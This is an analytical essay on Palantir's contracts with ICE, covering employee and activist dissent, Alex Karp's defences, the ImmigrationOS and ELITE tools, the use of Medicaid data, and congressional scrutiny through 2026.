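Activists had been asking Karp to cancel Palantir's ICE contracts since at least July 2018, when dozens of people took a letter to the Palo Alto office, according to BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Asking Palantir’s CEO To Cancel The Company’s Contract With ICE*. Mijente and other groups stepped up the campaign in 2019, with protests in New York and Palo Alto. In August, protesters chanted "Get out of our town!" outside the company's cafeteria, according to CBS News' *Anti-ICE Protesters Block Access to Palo Alto Software Company*. Media Alliance's *Close The Camps at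 Palantir 9/13* describes a march in which protesters covered the office's security cameras with umbrellas, then took a petition with 140,000 signatures to one of Karp's houses.

The campaign's clearest success was at the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, which Berkeley's law school helps to organise and Palantir had sponsored since 2011. In the spring of 2019 Mijente wrote to the organisers asking them to refuse the company's money, and more than 300 academics signed, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 49* (2019). The organisers at first refused, arguing that sponsors had no influence over the speakers or the content, but changed their minds within days. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor and one of the organisers, said in Bloomberg's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints* that attendees had objected strongly and that the demonstration outside had played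 no part. Google and Microsoft were also sponsors, and both had faced criticism over privacy. The loss cost Palantir little money, but the company had long presented its privacy controls as proof of good faith, and the objectors were privacy specialists.

Employees had also objected. In 2018 more than 200 signed a letter to Karp, according to *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019), which cites three people familiar with the matter. That is roughly one in twelve of the around 2,400 staff Palantir had in 2020. Steinberger writes in the profile that the letter expressed concern over ICE and reports no specific demand. Book Summaries likewise describes it as an objection to Palantir's relationship with ICE.

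The letter did not end the contract. In August 2019 news emerged of a new agreement with ICE, worth $16 million in its first year and about $49 million if ICE took up the options for two more years. TriplePundit, a business news site, called it unlikely that Palantir would give money from the work to charity, partly because the contract was so large.

Management eventually acknowledged the objection. Courtney Bowman, Palantir's director of privacy and civil liberties, signed the company's 2020 letter to Amnesty, which says that HSI's expanded immigration role was a cause for concern for many employees, "myself included", and accepts that the work raised legitimate questions about "our complicity". It also says that Palantir had declined contracts with ERO and the border agency because of the risk to migrants' rights. The letter is much franker than Karp's account at Davos. Steinberger's profile,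 published the following month, does not mention the letter.

### Karp's case for staying

Steinberger and Karp talked about ICE at length in late 2019, on a hike in Vermont. Karp said that he opposed Trump's immigration policies, but that progressives should want a secure border because it helps wages rise. He argued that the right wins when the left will not deal seriously with immigration. To the extent that Palantir helped preserve public order, he said, it was "empirically keeping the West more center-left".

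Karp had held a similar position for years. In a leaked video from 2015, he told staff that it made "no sense" to throw out hardworking people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). But a case for border control does not justify every way of enforcing it, and many people who want a secure border would object to using children to find and arrest their parents. The argument about wages also doesn't explain why the raids fell so heavily on workers. Amnesty International reports that a year after the Mississippi raids, ICE announced charges against four managers and none of the owners. Steinberger quotes the claims about wages and about keeping politics centre-left without testing either. The second is especially doubtful because ICE had already been using Palantir for about five years when Trump won in 2016.

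Karp's other main argument was that Palantir's customers had to be able to rely on it. If ICE had first approached Palantir after Trump took office, he said, the company would probably have turned the contract down, but that was "different than pulling the plug". If Palantir abandoned ICE, he argued, soldiers who depended on its software would wonder whether it might abandon them in the middle of a battle. According to SuperSummary, Karp argues in the book that companies cannot renege on obligations to the government just because they dislike a president.

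This argument has some merit, because an agency that runs its daily work on one company's software cannot easily replace it. FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when HSI retired it in late 2022. Two years later, HSI's own replacement had only a small fraction of that many users, according to Palantir's internal page. Palantir also refused new work from ERO, which fits the distinction between declining a contract and abandoning one.

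But Palantir could have left without reneging on anything. Mijente had listed the ICM contract as due for renewal on 25 September 2019. Palantir could have announced that it would not renew and helped HSI move to another system, which is very different from cutting off soldiers under fire. Instead it entered a new agreement while Trump was in office, shortly before Karp told Steinberger that he probably would not have signed with ICE under Trump. Steinberger does not challenge him on this in the profile.

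Palantir also had an obvious commercial interest in promising never to withdraw from government work. Around half of its business came from the US government, and it had gained when Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon artificial intelligence programme, after protests by Google employees. Karp had publicly attacked Google for withdrawing. He would not confirm that Palantir had taken over parts of Google's work, but Steinberger did.

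On the same hike, Karp suggested that activists ignored other technology companies with ICE contracts because their products were "not as effectual". He took the protests as a backhanded compliment. This is hard to reconcile with what he said at Davos a few months later, since software good enough to make activists single out Palantir was presumably making some difference to ICE's work.

Karp also said he had turned down a major tobacco company and the Saudi government, whose offer he described as lucrative, because he thought they might misuse the software. The profile's only source for the Saudi refusal is Karp himself. In 2016 he had said publicly that the tobacco company could have used the data to identify vulnerable communities to sell cigarettes to. Amnesty International cites this example against him, arguing that Palantir evidently could foresee harm from its software and act on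 it when it chose to. The refusals show that Karp had standards for customers, but he did not explain to Steinberger why ICE met them.

Palantir's supporters have a better argument when they point to the rest of HSI's work. One executive complained in the book that the media "talk about deportations" but never about what the company had done against trafficking and drugs. Rosen quotes the remark with approval in the Free Beacon. Leaving ICE would have affected those investigations too. Karp could have emphasized this more, but it is also a reason to ask for limits on how HSI used the software in immigration cases.

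### Covid data and ICE

In April 2020 the health department awarded Palantir two no-bid contracts, together worth nearly $25 million, to analyse data on the coronavirus. Progressive groups, human rights organisations and members of Congress feared that the Trump administration would use the information to find immigrants. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren and 15 other congressional Democrats told the health secretary in a six-page letter that Palantir's history with ICE compounded their concerns.

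A spokesperson for the department told Steinberger that its Covid data contained no personally identifiable information and that it was not sharing the data with ICE. The first assurance matters more because ICE could not have used totals, such as the number of cases in each county, to find anyone, whereas if the department held names or addresses, the public would have had to rely on its promise not to share them. The software drew on data from all 3,000 or so US counties, according to Book Summaries, but it also combined about 300 sources, and Steinberger does not report checking what each contained. He found no evidence that Covid data had reached ICE. In 2025, 404 Media reported that ICE planned to combine data from several departments, including health, but did not report that this included Covid records.

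## ICE and federal data in Trump's second term

Steinberger's epilogue runs to the summer of 2025. It covers a new platform for ICE, a New York Times report that Trump might compile a master list of Americans' personal data, an open letter from 13 former Palantir employees, and a conversation with Karp that July. By then Palantir was openly working for ERO, ICE's deportation division, after denying throughout Trump's first term that it worked for the division.

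### ImmigrationOS

On 11 April 2025 ICE awarded Palantir $30 million to build the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. The platform has three functions, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025). It helps ICE identify and arrest the people it most wants to remove, such as gang members and those who have overstayed visas. It also tracks people who leave the country voluntarily and makes the logistics of deportation more efficient. Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025) reports that Palantir had until 25 September to deliver it. Vincent writes in the New Statesman that ImmigrationOS will also mine social media and phone location records. This goes well beyond those three functions, and Vincent gives no source for it.

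The government's notice, ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), lists the ImmigrationOS award as a modification to an existing order. The order dates from September 2022, when Joe Biden was president, and pays Palantir to maintain and improve ICM, HSI's case system. Its potential value has since risen from $95.9 million to $159.4 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. ImmigrationOS accounts for less than half of that increase, so the potential value of the rest of the contract grew too.

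The work was new in substance, however. The legal justification in the notice is urgency, and the division listed as in need is ERO, although Palantir had said in 2020 that it had declined ERO contracts.

Karp's 2019 argument that customers must be able to rely on Palantir may justify maintaining ICM for HSI, but not building a deportation platform for ERO, a division that Palantir had previously turned away. Karp had said that Palantir would probably have refused ICE if the agency had first approached it under Trump, and ERO was in a very similar position in 2025. Palantir could reply that its customer is ICE as a whole, and that refusing an urgent request would have made it look unreliable. But Palantir itself had insisted on the distinction between the two divisions when criticized.

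The extension also made it easier for ICE to renew with Palantir again. In September 2025, ICE renewed its support for ImmigrationOS without open competition, on the grounds that only Palantir could do the work (ExecutiveGov, 2025). ImmigrationOS runs on top of ICM, so a rival would have had to replace ICM or build on Palantir's software.

### The master-list dispute

In May 2025 The New York Times reported that Palantir would play a central role in a White House plan to increase data sharing between federal agencies. In a passage quoted by The Intercept, the newspaper said this raised questions about whether Trump might compile a "master list of personal information on Americans".

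Karp called the report "ridiculous shit" on CNBC in June and said Palantir was the last platform anyone would choose "to unlawfully surveil people". On the All-In podcast later that year, one of the hosts, Trump's adviser David Sacks, raised the concern that Palantir had a large programme to collect data on Americans. "No, we are not surveilling," Karp replied, and after a pause added, "uh, U.S. citizens."

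These answers deny something the Times had not reported. Agencies can share data through Palantir's software without Palantir watching anyone. A government also does not need a single list, because officials who can search tax, health and immigration records together already have much of the power a list would give them.

The word "unlawfully" also matters. An official who wanted to spy on an ex-wife might well avoid software that logs every search, but a government that considers its programme legal, or expects nobody to stop it, has much less reason to worry about the log.

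On the podcast Karp went further, saying that Palantir's protections were the reason it "could never get the NSA or the FBI" to buy its product. The Intercept replied by citing documents it had published in 2017, which Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). They describe how analysts could import search results into Palantir from XKEYSCORE, a tool for searching intercepted emails, messages and web browsing from around the world. According to a British intelligence document, Palantir's computer scientists had developed the company's tools with analysts from several agencies over nearly three years.

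BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that Palantir's relationship with the NSA had ended two years earlier, citing an internal presentation by Karp. Perhaps the NSA never bought the software in the sense Karp meant, but if its analysts were using it, the safeguards had not deterred them. The documents do not cover federal data sharing in 2025, so they damage Karp's credibility more than they support the fear of a master list. They also make his assurance about US citizens hard to accept, because the NSA's foreign surveillance also collects Americans' messages, and Palantir could hardly know whose data its customers were analysing.

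Karp also told the podcast that a Democratic administration had once asked him to build a database of Muslims, and that Palantir had never done anything of the kind. The Intercept offers no corroboration. Common Dreams' *Dems Press Palantir on Trump-Era Contracts for 'Mega-Database' of Americans' Info* (2025) reports that congressional Democrats were already questioning the company about a possible "mega-database". Their concern, like the Times's question, was about what might happen, namely that the software "could be used" for domestic operations that violated Americans' rights.

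### Karp's conversation with Steinberger in July 2025

Also in May 2025, thirteen former employees published a letter accusing Palantir's leaders of abandoning the company's founding principles in working with the Trump administration. The 2018 letter had 200 or more signatories, but it was internal.

Steinberger met Karp over the Fourth of July weekend, after protests outside Palantir's offices and resignations over its contracts with the Israeli army. Karp said he was "sick and tired of left-wing people fostering right-wing populist movements" by refusing to be adults about the issues. Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025), which previewed the book, quotes him as saying he did not want endless conversations about Trump because the other side was "totally irresponsible". He complained that Democrats "won't do anything on immigration or Iran".

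Karp made much the same argument in 2019, but he also said then that he opposed Trump's immigration policies. The remarks that Axios and Vincent quote from the book include no such reservation.

"Being unpopular pays the bills," Karp added. Palantir had once been more sensitive about its reputation. Axios, citing the book, reports that during Trump's first term Thiel realised he had become a public relations liability and offered to leave the board. Unpopularity probably does not explain Palantir's financial success, however. Its share price more than doubled in 2025, which Albergotti attributes to the boom in artificial intelligence.

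Vincent finds the epilogue's account of this conversation "far from satisfying" and complains that most of it is paraphrase. He thinks Karp, his company and his politics had changed so much that they needed detailed examination, but he accepts that the book's timing was partly to blame. Steinberger was finishing a book due out in November while the story was unfolding. He could not have written about ELITE, the app that ICE uses to find people to arrest, because journalists did not reveal it until January 2026.

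Timing is a weaker excuse for the ImmigrationOS material. ICE had published the notice naming ERO in April, nearly three months before Steinberger and Karp met, and Steinberger knew Karp's earlier argument better than any other journalist. Karp's quoted answers are about the failings of the left and do not explain why Palantir had agreed to work for ERO.

### ELITE and the people who could use it

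ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting) shows ICE officers a map of people they might deport. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony, reports that officers can open a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many potential targets may live.

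On NPR, Steinberger had accepted that Palantir's software could be used to search for one particular person. With ELITE, ICE can also start from a neighbourhood, where its officers will meet many people they were not looking for.

The score measures how likely an address is to be right, not how strong the case for deportation is. If a score of 80 meant that 80 per cent of such addresses were correct, officers who visited 50 of them would go to about ten homes where the target did not live. Vincent argues that when a government lacks the expertise to judge what its data shows, the tools will "steer its hand". He was writing about ImmigrationOS before anyone had reported on ELITE, but ELITE's address scores are a good example of what worried him.

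In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) reports that the ELITE app appeared on deportation officers' phones during the crackdown in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26, just as ICE was adding more than 12,000 employees. Loftus cites a Reuters report that thousands of recruits started work before ICE had finished their background checks. Five ICE officials in different regions told him that every deportation officer's phone came with ELITE, and that officers with incomplete checks were still working in their areas. One officer hired during the surge said, "You can access it without full background clearance."

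All five spoke about their own agency. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responded to The Intercept. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior DHS official, warned that unvetted recruits could misuse the data. Palantir's access controls would not prevent this, because ICE had authorised the recruits.

Loftus also found that the government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE. Such assessments normally describe what personal data a system uses, who can see it and how long the agency keeps it. Amnesty International used a 2016 assessment of ICM to challenge Palantir's claims about ERO. Without a published assessment of ELITE, the public has had to rely on leaks and testimony. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for records of its use of Palantir's tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File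 Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

### Whether health records feed ELITE

ELITE's address scores draw on data from the health department and other government agencies, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, which is based on a leaked copy of the guide. Fortune (2026) identifies Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, as one of the sources.

ICE needs the address in a health file more than the medical details, as the police did in the example of Kate O'Neal. Patients have to give a health programme a current address to receive its letters, so its records are particularly good for finding people. Using them this way may also discourage immigrants from seeking care.

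In December 2025 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Medicaid officials could give ICE certain details, including home addresses and dates of birth, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued to stop the data sharing. The officials then went beyond the ruling, according to Joffe-Block's NPR report *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). On 7 January 2026 they sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, some of whom were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

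ICE passed the January dataset to Palantir. Chhabria suspended the sharing in late May, but Medicaid officials later sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, then discovered that half a dozen users still had copies of the original. Alberto Briseno, an HSI official, said in a court declaration that ICE had not used the re-sent file for law enforcement. He acknowledged that it was technically difficult to be sure ICE had found every version.

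When the states asked what officials had done to make sure Palantir had purged the data, they learned that ICE had shared it in a Microsoft Teams chat and that someone had deleted it from the chat. Deleting it there would not remove any copy an engineer had already downloaded. A redacted transcript appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file, but the company did not immediately tell NPR whether it had.

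Joffe-Block mentions ELITE right after describing the transfer but does not report that this dataset went into the app, and ICE might have sent the file for some other purpose. The episode is still awkward for Palantir, whose defenders stress that customers keep control of their own data. ICE sent Palantir records on millions of people, including some that ICE should never have had. Because the file was sent through a chat, access controls and an audit trail inside ELITE would have been of little help.

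The health department's 2020 assurance to Steinberger was about Covid data, but the Medicaid case shows that such an assurance can offer little protection once policy changes. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that Chhabria has also ordered 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of his injunction. He was unsure how it should apply to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

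### Dissent among Palantir's staff

By the end of 2025, some current employees were uneasy too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in December that some staff were discussing whether Palantir should end the contract if ICE used the technology for extrajudicial actions or in breach of the company's civil liberties principles. The newspaper could not establish whether senior executives were involved in the discussions. That condition would be hard to apply, since Palantir says it does not police how customers use its products.

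In January 2026 an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot dead Renee Good, an American citizen. Later that month a Border Patrol officer killed Alex Pretti in the same city, which caused anger inside and outside Palantir. No evidence connects Palantir's software to either death, and in 2020 the company said it had declined to work for the border agency. But ICE was using Palantir's app to help choose where to go during the same crackdown.

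The doubts continued into the spring. Fortune's *Palantir staff question company’s commitment to civil liberties* (2026), drawing on a report in Wired, suggested that employees were no more comfortable with the administration's use of force than the public was. In a Politico poll, half of Americans had called Trump's immigration actions too aggressive. It is unclear how many employees objected, but the company continued to take on more work. In 2026 DHS signed a five-year purchasing agreement with Palantir worth $1 billion, more than thirty times the original award for ImmigrationOS. Such agreements usually set terms for future orders without committing the buyer to spend the full amount. But this one was new and signed with the Trump administration, so Karp could not defend it as keeping an old promise.

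### The audit trail and Congress

Karp had given Albergotti a different defence in December 2025. He said of ICE's operations that "nobody likes to see that on American streets", then said that controlling the border was important. He believed that elections or other means would eventually hold those in power to account. In Albergotti's paraphrase, the software's audit trail reflects this belief, since a future administration might use it to scrutinise everything ICE was doing. Karp thought it absurd to say that democratic accountability had ended, because he had never met anyone who believed that only one party could still win.

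He was right about the elections. In November 2026 the Democrats won both the House and the Senate, with control starting the following January. *Can Democrats deliver on a promise to rein in ICE?* (Terpstra, 2026) says subpoenas will be the party's strongest tool against ICE, although funding and the White House will limit what it can do.

Twenty-six House Democrats asked Palantir and 11 other companies on 25 November how DHS was using their products. Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies* reports that they feared DHS was collecting data on people engaged in activities protected by the First Amendment, such as protest. In early December, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee demanded answers about ICE's use of unvetted and undertrained agents. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin and Jayapal Demand Answers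 on Record ICE Detention Deaths* (2026) lists this among the subjects they will pursue once they have a majority, but until then the companies can ignore the letters.

Investigators with subpoenas could ask ICE for ELITE's logs and compare the usernames with the dates when recruits passed their background checks. That would be a good use of an audit trail and a proper test of Karp's argument, but ICE would have to have kept complete logs and be willing to hand them over. Even a thorough investigation would come too late for people ICE had already deported, so reviewing searches afterward cannot replace limits on who may search and for what.

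### Karp's statement that the crackdown went too far

A week after the midterm elections, Karp told Politico's Playbook newsletter that Trump's approach to immigration "kinda went too far". Hilden (2026), in *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem*, quotes the interview and notes that a year earlier Karp had described "extreme skepticism" towards immigration as a progressive position. Trump had just conceded on television that the crackdown may have been "too tough". According to Pequeño (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Says He Is Open To Backing Democrats*, Karp was pleased to hear Trump say "in public now what I've been saying in private".

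Nobody outside those private conversations can check this. Karp's remark to Albergotti does show some discomfort eleven months before the election, when saying so was less convenient, but the timing of the stronger statement is suspicious. He also told Politico that he had been a Democrat his "whole life" and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". But Zhang (2026) points out in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto* that he had given $1 million to Trump's political fund MAGA Inc. in 2024 and another million for the inauguration. Palantir had just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, to advise it ahead of possible congressional investigations.

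Karp will have a chance to act on his new position without abandoning a customer mid-contract. The ICE order that includes ImmigrationOS was for five years from September 2022, so it should expire in autumn 2027. Palantir could then keep supporting HSI's criminal investigations but decline to renew its work for ERO.
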